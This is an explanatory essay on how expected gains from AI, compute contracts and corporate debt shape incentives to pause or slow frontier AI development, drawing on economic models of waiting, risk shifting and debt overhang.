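# How expectations of coming AI abundance change incentives to slow or pause AI development

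## What it would mean to be committed to scaling AI

Expected AI abundance is the belief that more capable AI will soon bring very large gains in income, health and output. People act on that belief before the gains arrive. Technology companies build data centres, lenders finance them, households own shares in the companies, and governments count on the growth. Much of this activity is based on the assumption that *scaling* will continue, which means training ever more capable models with more computing power, data and research. A *model* is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

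Some of the people placing these bets also think that AI is advancing too fast to be safe. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls the pace of AI, says flatly that the money makes it harder for them, and for governments, to slow down. It argues that capital "bets on speed" and so "will not let the companies slow down either", and supports this with an estimate of the size of Anthropic's computing contracts. Large contracts are good evidence of a large bet, but they don't show that the bet determines whether companies or governments slow down.

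### The claim in steps

The argument has five steps, and each could fail separately:

1. People expect very large gains from more capable AI.
2. They spend and borrow against those gains.
3. Their bets lose value if development slows.
4. The people who hold the bets therefore resist slowing, or cannot afford it.
5. Restraint becomes less likely than it would have been without the bets.

Heavy investment commits developers and governments to scaling AI if it makes stopping harder than it would have been without the investment. Continued scaling is not enough to show this, because developers might have carried on anyway. A government could also stop training despite being committed in this sense, if it would have stopped sooner or more easily without the investment.

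People can expect large gains from AI, and even invest in it, and still want to slow it down. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei 2026), argues for slowing down, but it also says that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and "create a world of abundance". In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) writes that the people most worried about AI catastrophe had given him mostly bullish investment advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, because they also expect the technology to transform the economy.

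Technology firms were spending on data centres before borrowing became a common way to fund them. West (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that large technology firms had paid for data centres out of revenue, but that construction increasingly relies on complex and opaque financing.

It is not clear that the bets would lose value in a slowdown. After industry leaders called for a slower pace in September 2026, *Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (Reuters, 2026) described some unease about the AI-led rally in share prices, but also investors who thought guardrails could help the sector. A month later, *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) reported a Wall Street veteran's view that a slowdown could extend the boom. An investor who fears a crash more than a delay might well prefer a slowdown.

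A company's bet on scaling AI can block a slowdown in two ways. First, the company may choose to resist one. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, and the essay *Stop AI Now* argues that stopping gets harder every day as those companies get richer. Second, a company may want to slow down but be unable to afford it because it owes payments that only growth can cover.

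To resist a slowdown, shareholders also need some power over the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, the founders' holding company has 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders. A trust whose trustees have no financial interest can elect a majority of the board. Outside shareholders therefore could not simply vote down a slowdown at Anthropic, but they could sell their shares or refuse to buy more the next time the company needs money.

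Debt can also slow AI development. Mills (2026), in *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects*, found that financiers were losing faith that the spending could pay off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that companies may cut their scaling investment sharply if revenue disappoints. That would slow development, though nobody would have chosen the slowdown for safety reasons.

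### The basic terms

A *sunk cost* is money already spent that no later choice can recover. If a family has paid for a non-refundable ski trip and wakes up with flu, the money is lost whether or not they travel, so it is no reason to go, though people often go anyway. The sensible comparison is between the cost still to come and the gain still to come. Carrying on can pass this test. Finishing a half-built data centre costs less than building a new one, which is a good reason to finish it. An outsider who sees a developer carry on cannot easily tell whether it has made this comparison correctly or is continuing because of what it has already spent.

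*Leverage* is the share of an investment paid for with borrowed money. If a buyer puts $100,000 into a $500,000 house and borrows the other $400,000, leverage is 80%. If the price then falls by 10%, the buyer loses $50,000, half of the original stake. In Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?*, the economist Loretta Mester observed that the large cloud companies have taken on more debt and that suppliers are funding their own customers. Jonathan Parker of MIT found the supplier loans somewhat reassuring because they keep more of the risk inside the AI sector and out of banks and pension funds. If Parker is right, a government that looks only at total debt will somewhat overestimate the danger of a slowdown.

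A *compute commitment* is a contract to buy or lease computing capacity over future years, and the buyer often has to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic has promised at least $475 billion for future cloud computing and owes much of it regardless of use, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic says in its S-1 filing, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted $131 billion on hand, which would carry the company through a short delay much more easily than a long one.

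*Lock-in* means that earlier choices have made changing course much harder than it once was. A couple who move to a suburb without buses can still give up their car, but now they would have to sell the house as well. The ski trip involves a sunk cost but no lock-in, since staying at home costs nothing extra. The degree of lock-in for AI probably varies by cause. Barnett classes society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse and the companies' political influence as reversible.

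A *pause* means that developers stop training models beyond a given capability, either for a set time or until a condition is met. A *slowdown*, or *pacing*, means that they continue development at a deliberately lower speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and a slower pace necessary. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by hard negotiation with China. A pause might make it impossible to meet financial commitments that a slowdown would barely affect.

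### Running models and training stronger ones

A society can depend on AI without being committed to scaling it, because people can keep running existing models even if developers stop training larger ones. Training a model also takes far more chips than running it to answer users' requests. By Barnett's figures, a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train a frontier model that will then run on a few. The plan for restraint in *The Closing Window* relies on this gap. States would ban training above a set amount of computing but let people keep running the models they already have, so a hospital that depends on this year's model would keep it. This lowers both the material and the political burden of the ban. The plan works only until somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model, after which states would have to police the running of models as well, which is far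 harder.

The developers' finances are harder to divide. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models. About 80% of this spending therefore went to work that a pause would restrict. A pause would remove the need for that work's computing, but the supply contracts would still be running, so the company would have to find another use for the capacity. The obvious use is running existing models for more paying customers.

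Developers can change how they divide computing between training and running existing models. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that they could keep enlarging their training runs for another year or two by giving training a bigger share of the computing they have. They could also shift computing away from training, so a contract for computing effectively commits them to train only if demand for existing models cannot grow fast enough to pay for the capacity.

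### Slowing alone and slowing together

A developer that slows alone loses ground to its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the standard model for this problem, in which each side does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both held back. More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers described the same pressure in a 2026 statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked for the ability to brake, not for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains.

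Developers need not lose their leads if they all slow down together. If every developer moves at half speed, their order stays the same. A joint halt can erase a lead, because developers below the agreed limit can catch up while those already at it wait. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for such a halt, lists the loss of America's technological lead among its drawbacks, along with costs to industry and financial markets.

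It also matters which companies and countries slow down together. Within the United States, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warns that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter developers from cooperating on safety even where cooperation clearly helps. Amodei's second essay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), puts the leading US companies rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If both estimates are right, a slowdown by US companies alone would use up their lead over China long before the risk became very small.

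### Other reasons for not slowing

At least three things besides committed money could explain a commitment to scaling AI. First, companies compete for customers, researchers and position. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a declaration that the company will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI, and that it will not pace itself unilaterally except by admitting outside evaluators. Second, the United States competes with China, and the first reason Amodei gives for rejecting a pause is the danger that authoritarian states will build powerful AI first. Third, some people believe that more people will die if AI is delayed. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and the first essay gives this as a source of personal urgency.

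These reasons come apart, partly, when one asks what each predicts under the two kinds of slowdown.

| Reason for not slowing | One developer slows alone | All developers slow together |
|---|---|---|
| Committed money | That developer's investors and lenders may lose | Investors and lenders across the industry may lose |
| Competition between companies | Rivals take customers, researchers and the lead | No reason left, provided each can check the others |
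| Rivalry with China | A weak reason while other US developers keep up the pace | No reason left only if China takes part and others can verify it |
| Belief that delay costs lives | A weak reason, since rivals still deliver most of the benefits | A strong reason |

A company that refuses to slow down alone but would sign a verified agreement to do so is probably worried about competition. If it would refuse the agreement too, it has some other motive, but we can't tell from the table whether that motive is committed money or concern for patients, because both predict a refusal.

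Comparing people who own a stake in AI with people who don't would not cleanly separate the effect of the stake from the effect of expecting large benefits. Those who expect the largest benefits are also the most likely to invest or to take a job at a frontier developer. Barnett notes that the leaders of AI companies got there partly by believing in the upside, and that they stand to gain enormously from continuing. Financial and competitive motives also overlap. Developers sign compute commitments to keep up with one another, and much of the revenue a developer would lose by slowing alone is from customers who would move to a rival.

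Asking people for their reasons does not solve this problem. The essay *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* argues that a developer considering a pause weighs a sure loss of profit against an uncertain catastrophe, and that this pressure biases its beliefs towards continuing. If that is right, an executive can sincerely cite competition with China or the sick people AI could help and still be influenced by profit. Amodei's second essay gives three reasons for rejecting a pause, none of them financial: authoritarian states, the benefits of AI, and a belief that AI can be built safely. This list is good evidence of what Amodei thinks, but much weaker evidence of what would change his mind.

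### Why 2026, and what could count as evidence

Amodei argued in his first essay that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling stronger ones. By the autumn of 2026, slowing had become a practical question, as heads of frontier developers were calling for a slower pace while their companies owed payments on computing for years to come. Several kinds of evidence bear on how financial commitments and high hopes affect the decision to slow, but none is sufficient. Economists can use formal models to show that debt or high hopes would change a rational decision under certain assumptions, but not how large the effect is in this industry. Experimenters can vary a sunk cost or an ownership stake while holding everything else fixed, though usually with small sums and no rival state involved. Statistical studies cover many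 real firms and regulators, but heavily indebted firms differ from others in more than their debt. Historians can trace the whole sequence from boom to restraint or its failure, but only in a handful of cases, which they chose knowing how they ended. Company accounts show who has staked how much, but not how those stakes affect decisions. The attempts to slow AI in 2025 and 2026 come closest to the decision itself, but there are few of them, and money, competition, China and hope were all present at once, which makes their effects hard to separate.

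## Models of the price of waiting when large gains are expected

Even a developer with no debts might think it has a lot to lose by waiting if it expects AI to bring enormous gains. Economists and philosophers have modelled the choice of whether to wait, and in several of their models, larger gains do surprisingly little to strengthen the case for hurrying.

### Deploy now or wait a year

Imagine a society that could deploy a very powerful AI today. With probability *p* the result is a catastrophe that leaves nothing of value. Otherwise society gets a future worth *V*. Deploying now is therefore worth

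(1 − *p*)*V*

Society could instead wait *T* years. Meanwhile it enjoys its present income, worth *S* in total, and safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe by *r*. But the good future now starts later, and people value later benefits less, at a *discount rate* of *d* per year. Waiting is worth

*S* + exp(−*dT*)(1 − *p* + *r*)*V*

The term exp(−*dT*) is the share of a benefit's value that remains when the benefit arrives *T* years late, where *d* is the annual discount rate. At a rate of 2%, a one-year delay leaves about 98% of the value.

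Suppose the risk is 10%, and a year's wait would cut it by 3 percentage points. If *V* is the value of AI that goes well, deploying now is worth 0.900*V*. At a discount rate of 2%, waiting is worth 0.912*V* plus a year's income, so waiting is better however large *V* is. At 5%, waiting is worth only 0.885*V* plus a year's income. Waiting therefore loses about 1.5% of *V*, which is more than a year's income once *V* exceeds about 65 years of present income. At a 5% discount rate, a permanent income is worth 20 times its yearly amount, so to pass this threshold society only has to expect AI to make everyone a little over three times as rich permanently.

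This table shows which choice is better, and by how many years of present income:

| Value of the good future, in years of present income | Discount rate of 2% | Discount rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Waiting, by 1.2 | Waiting, by 0.7 |
| 100 | Waiting, by 2.2 | Deploying, by 0.5 |
| 1,000 | Waiting, by 12.6 | Deploying, by 14.4 |

The effect of a bigger *V* depends on whether the discount rate is above or below about 3.3%, the natural logarithm of 0.93/0.90. Below that rate, a bigger *V* strengthens the case for waiting, because there is more to lose in a catastrophe. Above it, a bigger *V* eventually favours deploying. Expected abundance therefore mostly strengthens the choice that risk and impatience already favour. It can still change the choice of an impatient society. In the 5% column, a society that raises its expectations from 20 years of income to 100 switches from waiting to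 deploying, but no increase would cause that switch at a discount rate of 2%.

The result also depends on waiting to reduce risk. If the year of waiting removed no risk, deploying would be the better choice even at 2%, once *V* exceeded about 56 years of income. Someone who expects safety research to achieve little can therefore oppose a delay without being especially impatient or greedy.

### How much risk abundance is worth

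The calculation above treats twice the income as twice as good. Most economists think extra income matters less to people as they get richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2024, Jones (2023) asked how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses value.

In Jones's first model, each year that society runs AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. Society should stop when a year of life becomes worth 10 years of consumption, because 10 is the ratio of the growth rate to the yearly risk. Americans today value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 each, so a year of life is worth about 6 years of consumption to them. As they get richer, consumption matters less to them and this figure rises towards 10.

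The ratio of growth to risk needed to justify running the AI rises at a rate that depends on the curvature of utility (γ). When γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, and society should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having taken a 4% risk. When γ is 3, it should stop after about two and a half years and a 2% risk. If the yearly danger is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio of growth to risk is only 5, below the initial requirement of 6, so society should not run the AI at all under any of these three values. Jones admits to having made up both risk figures, so how much the answer changes with the assumptions is more informative than any one answer.

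A second model replaces the yearly danger with a single risk at the moment of adoption. It also lets AI reduce deaths from other causes. Without AI, incomes grow at 2% a year and people live to 100 on average. The table gives the highest risk of extinction that society should accept:

| What AI brings if it goes well | γ close to 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
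| Infinite income at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year, and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite income at once, and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

With γ at 2, going from fast growth to infinite income raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points. In this version of the model, well-being is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. Infinite income would therefore improve life by only a sixth, and ordinary growth would deliver half of that improvement anyway.

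The value of longer lives has no such ceiling. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy to 200 years, and a person weighing that gain against extinction is comparing years of life gained with years of life lost. The acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%. If γ is 2 or more, the range Jones finds more plausible, a promise to cure diseases is a much stronger reason to take risks with AI than a promise to make everyone rich.

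Jones's limits apply to a choice between adopting now and never adopting. Jones points out that delay may be better while safety work can still lower the risk. Suppose a society would accept a 29% risk if it had to decide today. Under the waiting model, it should still wait a year to reduce the risk to 26%, provided that *V* is large and the society's discount rate is below about 4%.

### Delay and the people now alive

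In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers when to launch a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, counting only the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 of them die every day, and a superintelligence might be able to stop ageing. Bostrom compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. The average person has about 40 years left, but would have about 1,400 if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. On these figures, launching at once is better than never launching unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

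The limits fall apart as a guide to timing once people can wait for a safer launch. Bostrom assumes that safety work removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk each year, while people go on dying at their usual rate. The best wait is then

(1/*k*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *k*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the risk today, *k* is the rate at which it falls, *m*₀ is the present death rate and *m*₁ is the death rate after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero. A risk of 10% that falls by 30% a year, roughly the case in the first worked example, justifies a wait of about 15 months. In Bostrom's own results, a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year justifies more than nine years, while a 5% risk that falls at the same speed justifies none. Long waits make sense only if the risk is high and safety research makes middling progress. If progress is fast,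 the work is soon done, and if it is very slow, people die waiting for very little.

In Bostrom's model, impatience can favour either waiting or speed. Adding a 3% discount rate lengthens the best wait for a 20% risk falling by 10% a year from eight months to over two and a half years. The wait grows because most of the gain is extra centuries of life, which an impatient person values little. But if life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, it is best to launch at once, because an impatient person wants the better life soon. Bostrom finds that making life 1,000 or 10,000 times better gives much the same answer as making it modestly better.

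Counting future generations changes the answer far more. Bostrom did so in an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), and concluded that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. The waiting model gives the same result when the discount rate is close to zero. At a rate of one in a million per year, a cut in risk from 10% to 7% would be worth a delay of about 33,000 years. Much of the disagreement about pausing AI may therefore be about whose lives count, which forecasts of AI's benefits cannot settle.

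### Harm that cannot be undone

In the models so far, society knows the odds and has one chance to launch AI. In practice, society may adopt AI gradually and learn how dangerous it is along the way. The best policy in that case depends on whether society can reverse a mistake.

Suppose a technology is 90% likely to be safe. It brings a benefit of 10 a year if it is safe and does damage of 50 a year if it isn't, and society will find out which after one year. Adopting it now gives an expected first-year gain of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so society should adopt it at once if it can drop the technology on finding it harmful. But if the damage, once begun, lasts for 20 years whatever anyone does, the expected damage rises to 0.1 × 50 × 20 = 100, against an expected benefit of 9 from starting a year earlier, and waiting is better. Doubling both the benefit and the damage changes neither conclusion.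 So if a more powerful AI would do more good and more harm in the same proportion, its larger potential benefits are not a reason to adopt it sooner.

Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) is the standard formal treatment of this problem. According to Jones's summary, it shows that delaying a technology with large benefits and large harms can be best if the harms are somewhat irreversible.

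That argument requires society to learn something while it waits. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by waiting from learning by doing, where people discover a technology's effects only by scaling it up. They classify Acemoglu and Lensman's model as learning by waiting. Some dangers of AI, such as its effects on jobs or elections, may become visible with time. Others may appear only in stronger models, in which case waiting would not reveal them. The larger the share of learning that comes from doing, the weaker the case for stopping completely rather than advancing slowly and watching for problems.

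### The cost of capping the risk

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, worked out how much an AI developer's customers would lose from a slowdown. In the model, a regulator promises that the chance of catastrophe in any month will not exceed a set ceiling, and that no stage of development will arrive more than a year late, because by then a rival would have caught up.

Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgments. At full speed, AI goes from automating software engineering to beating top experts at almost everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance that humans lose control of it. The ceiling on that risk is about 5% a month across three companies. The final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. If the developer put all its computing into safety, each halving would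 take about 2.9 months, and all of them about 17. The developer has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year's grace, but it also needs some of its computing to build the model.

The 2.9 months is a guess, since nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety research removes. If research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could keep both promises. At 69% or more, the developer can certainly keep both by spending the first year entirely on safety and then following its original development path a year late. By then its computing has quadrupled, so it can match the old pace with an eighth of its computing instead of half, and devote the rest to safety. Even at 69%, this policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

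The loss from waiting depends heavily on the period over which it is measured. Under this policy, customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, but all of it over the first two. If the regulator can be sure that safety research is at least as productive as Gan assumes, another policy reduces the loss to about 4% over five years and about half over the first two. A company that has to satisfy its customers or investors within two years would find either policy close to ruinous, while one that could wait five years might find either well worth accepting.

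Gan and Bostrom also disagree about when a pause should start. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the dangerous system itself to study, so he recommends moving quickly to that point and pausing before deployment. In Gan's main scenario, a one-year pause helps most at the very start, when it cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. The best start moves to the ninth month only if research becomes three times as productive along the way and half of the early lessons go out of date. The dispute is about how well lessons from weaker models apply to stronger ones. If Bostrom is right, a pause is most useful when the rewards are close, which is probably when people will find it hardest to wait.

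Both also warn that slowing down can backfire. In Gan's scenario, if safety research achieves nothing, forcing a developer to spend less on capabilities raises the risk by about five points, because the world lives longer with dangerous models. Bostrom adds that pausing too early may look pointless and use up the willingness to pause later.

### Who is impatient

In Bostrom's formula, the best launch date differs from person to person. With the same 10% risk falling by 30% a year, someone with 60 years left to live should want to wait about two years and five months, while anyone with less than about 25 years left should want to launch at once. Bostrom concludes that the old and the ill should generally prefer an earlier launch, as should the poor, who have less to lose and more to gain. The old may still prefer to wait for their grandchildren's sake, though the young may want an earlier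 launch for their parents' sake. Jones reaches the same conclusion about the poor because an extra dollar does more for them, which makes a gamble on growth worth more to them.

By this reasoning, AI company executives should be patient, since most are rich and many are young. But Bostrom mentions glory, profit and influence as reasons some people might want to speed up AI, and an executive gets these only by being in charge when it succeeds. For an executive who cares only about these rewards, a 10% chance of leaving the job each year acts like a discount rate of about 10%, three times the dividing line in the first worked example. Fear that a rival will get there first has a similar effect. Debts due before the gains arrive are another reason to press on.

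Elected officials also have short horizons. An official with an even chance of losing office next year has little selfish reason to protect gains that will come in ten years. But impatient people prefer whichever course brings benefits first and harms later, so officials won't necessarily want to hurry AI development. If AI takes voters' jobs before it cures their illnesses, an official who thinks only of the next election should want to delay it.

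Bostrom also describes the opposite failure, in which the launch never happens. If the people who control it are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have good reasons of its own to wait a few more decades.

### Why companies and societies choose differently

A company and society can disagree about how fast to develop a technology even if they are equally patient. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, both discount the future at the same rate, but the company either bears less of the harm or captures more of the gain. Suppose that scaling up a technology is equally likely to bring society a benefit of 10 or a loss of 20, so that society loses 5 on average. If the company gets the same benefit but suffers only a quarter of the loss, it gains 2.5 on average and goes ahead. This conflict is probably sharpest over disasters short of extinction, because a company can survive damage it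 does to others, whereas extinction would kill its executives too.

A regulator that taxed the company for the harm would need to know how the company values its gains and losses and what it has learned in private. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator can do without this knowledge by capping how far the company may have scaled the technology by each date, and revising the cap as evidence comes in. The cap follows the path that the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself. The company may go slower, and because it is more eager than society to scale, any private reason it has for holding back is good for society too. No other rule gives society a better guarantee in the worst case.

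They also prove that, among rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one that a regulator will not later have reason to replace with a better one. This is useful for a policy that has to survive an AI boom. But the proof assumes that the regulator cares only about society's welfare and that there are no rival states. A government that had come to rely on AI companies for growth or tax revenue might want faster development and so set a looser limit.

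## Models of how debt and fixed investment change a company's choice

Suppose a developer has spent 100 on a training run and needs another 40 to finish it. If the finished model will bring in 50, the developer should finish it, even though the whole project will lose 90. If the model will bring in only 30, the developer should stop. The 100 is a sunk cost, so it doesn't affect either decision.

A rational company would therefore never keep scaling just because it had already spent a lot. But past spending can change future costs, which a rational company does consider. Borrowing also matters, because it changes who gets the gains and who bears the losses.

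### Computing that the company must pay for anyway

Suppose a unit of computing costs a developer 10. Under its contract, the developer owes the supplier 8 whether or not it uses the unit, and running the unit costs the other 2. Signing the contract is worthwhile only if the developer expects to earn at least 10 from each unit. After signing, running a unit is better than leaving it idle whenever it earns more than 2.

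This makes a pause more expensive. If training earns 12 per unit, a developer that gives up training before it signs loses a profit of 2. If it pauses after signing and leaves the computers idle, it loses 12 in revenue and saves 2 in running costs, so the pause costs 10. If it instead earns 5 by serving customers with the computers, the pause costs 7. If it sublets them for 6 to a tenant who pays the running costs, the pause costs 4.

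Each of these figures is also the maximum expected harm to itself that a self-interested developer will accept. If accidents and lawsuits from training would cost it 5 per unit on average, it would not sign the contract, but it will train if it has already signed and can't find a tenant. The contract has changed what the developer loses by stopping, so this is not the sunk cost fallacy.

Much therefore depends on what others would pay for spare computing capacity. Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* says that faster chips displace older ones every two or three years, and that nobody yet knows what a used chip is worth. It also warns that if several large developers stopped paying at once, many chips could reach the market together and push prices down. A joint pause might also lower prices this way.

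On the other hand, a joint pause would slow the rate at which a developer's models go out of date. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) models a developer's capability relative to the frontier as falling at a rate equal to the ordinary decay of its systems plus the speed at which the frontier advances. If those rates were 5% and 40% a year, a developer would have to replace 45% of its relative capability each year to keep its place. If everyone stopped advancing, it would have to replace only 5%. The developer could then put some of the money it now spends on keeping up towards its contracts.

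### Gambling with lenders' money

Suppose a developer will be worth either 150 or 30, with equal chance, if it continues scaling, and 95 for certain if it pauses. Continuing is worth 90 on average, so an owner without debts should pause.

If the company owes 80, the owner gets what remains after the lenders are paid. Continuing leaves the owner 70 if it goes well. If it goes badly, the lenders take all 30 and the owner gets nothing, but doesn't have to make up the missing 50, because shareholders are not liable for a company's debts. Continuing is therefore worth 35 to the owner on average, while pausing is worth 15. The owner now prefers to continue, which on average gains the owner 20 and costs the lenders 25.

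The debt at which the owner changes course is easy to find. For any debt *D* between 30 and 95, the owner gets ½(150 − *D*) from continuing and 95 − *D* from pausing. These are equal when

75 − *D*/2 = 95 − *D*

which gives *D* = 40. With more debt than that, the owner continues.

| Debt | Owner's average from continuing | Owner's return from pausing | Lenders' average from continuing | Lenders' return from pausing |
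|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 70 | 75 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 55 | 55 | 35 | 40 |
| 60 | 45 | 35 | 45 | 60 |
| 80 | 35 | 15 | 55 | 80 |

Economists call this *risk shifting*. The owners of an indebted firm prefer gambles because lenders bear much of the loss. In the classic account, *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) compare it to playing poker on borrowed money with only a small stake of one's own. A debt of 20 has no effect in the table because the company can repay it even in the bad outcome. The size of a developer's debt therefore matters less than whether the developer might be unable to repay it.

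Risk shifting makes owners favour whichever course is financially riskier, which could be pausing. A developer might have a reliable business training slightly better models each year but not know whether its customers would stay through a pause. Heavy debt would then make pausing more attractive because it would be the riskier choice. Risk shifting encourages scaling only if building the next model is the riskier choice, which seems likely for a company spending most of its money on that model.

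Lenders can anticipate this, and if they expect the owner to continue, they will lend only 55 in return for a promised repayment of 80. The owner then gets 90 in total, 55 from the loan and 35 from the shares, whereas a believable promise to pause would have brought in 95. The owner would therefore like to make that promise before borrowing, but would like to break it afterward. Charging higher interest compensates the lenders for the gamble but doesn't discourage the owner from taking it.

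Jensen and Meckling explain that lenders cannot just forbid the gamble, because a contract that fully protected them would have to cover most of what the company does, and they would almost have to run the company themselves. Even a perfect contract would protect only the lenders and the owner. If continuing were worth 100 on average, both could agree to continue, however dangerous that was for everyone else.

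The same conflict affects the decision to close a company. Décamps and Faure-Grimaud (2002), in *Excessive continuation and dynamic agency costs of debt*, modelled an indebted company whose prospects change over time. Staying open preserves a chance of recovery, but owners and lenders value that chance differently, and owners keep the company open too long. An AI developer that is losing money may therefore stay open even when closing would be better for its owners and lenders combined.

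### When debt stops a company from investing

Debt can also leave a company without money to scale. Suppose a developer has assets of 50 and owes 80. It finds a project that costs 10 and returns 25, a gain of 15. If the owners put in the 10, the company would have 75, all of which would go to the lenders. The owners would lose their 10, so they refuse. They would agree only if the project returned at least 40, because the first 30 would cover the gap between the company's assets and its debts.

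This is *debt overhang*, in which owners refuse worthwhile investments because lenders would take most of the gain. Myers's 1976 working paper *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, which became a standard article a year later, showed that debt overhang also limits how much a company can borrow. Each extra promise to repay lenders makes the company more likely to turn down good projects later, which makes it worth less now. Beyond some point, promising to repay more gets the company a smaller loan. If lenders and owners expect the company to turn down good projects next year, its debt also becomes riskier this year, and the owners have less reason to invest this year too.

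Overhang and risk shifting can occur together, because, as Myers noticed, owners who reject a safe project due to existing debt may still fund a sufficiently risky one. Suppose the project still costs 10 and returns 25 on average, but it now has a one-in-four chance of returning 100 and otherwise returns nothing. If it succeeds, the company has 150 and the owners keep 70 after repaying the debt. A one-in-four chance of 70 is worth 17.5, which is more than the 10 the project costs, so the owners fund it.

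For an AI developer, the gamble might be a training run that could put it ahead of every rival. The safe project might be better security, or research to make its existing models more reliable. Myers counts maintenance, research and staff training as investments that owners can refuse in this way. Heavy debt could therefore lead a developer to cut safety work before it cuts its largest training run, even if it can't afford everything it had planned.

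Which effect is stronger depends partly on where the money comes from. A company can gamble with cash it already holds, but debt overhang discourages investment when the company has to ask its owners for more. Frontier developers often need new money. If their prospects worsened, much of any new shareholders' investment would go to existing lenders, so scaling could slow for lack of funds.

Neither effect appears while expectations for AI are high. If everyone expects the developer with debts of 80 to be worth at least 100, its debt looks safe and its owners have no reason to gamble or hold back. High expectations also let it borrow more. The debt begins to distort its choices when expectations fall, which could happen because investors are disappointed with AI or because a government proposes a slowdown.

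### Indebted rivals

The models so far assume the developer has no competitors. Brander and Lewis (1986), in *Oligopoly and Financial Structure*, modeled two rivals that choose how much to borrow and then how much to produce, before they know how strong demand will be.

Suppose two companies sell the same AI service. The profit on each unit is 18 minus the total number of units sold if demand is strong, and 12 minus that total if demand is weak. Strong and weak demand are equally likely. Without debt, each company sells 5 units and earns 25 on average. Suppose instead that one of them owes 20, which it cannot pay if demand is weak. Its shareholders get nothing in that case, so the company chooses its output as if demand will be strong and sells 7 units. The extra supply lowers the rival's profit on each unit, so the rival cuts back to 4. If both companies owe 20, each sells 6.

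This table gives a company's average profit before it pays its lenders:

| | Rival owes nothing | Rival owes 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Company owes nothing | 25 | 16 |
| Company owes 20 | 28 | 18 |

Each company earns more by borrowing, whatever the other does, but when both borrow, both earn less than if neither had. Brander and Lewis describe this as a magnified prisoner's dilemma. They compare an indebted company to a football team that is behind late in the game and takes chances it would normally avoid, because otherwise it will lose.

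The result holds if extra output is worth most when times are good, but Brander and Lewis show that it reverses if extra output is worth most when times are bad. They give advertising as a possible example, since a company may need it more in a weak market. More computing for AI is probably worth most when demand is strong, in which case debt encourages expansion. But if a developer trained its next model mainly as insurance against falling behind, debt could weaken its reason to do so.

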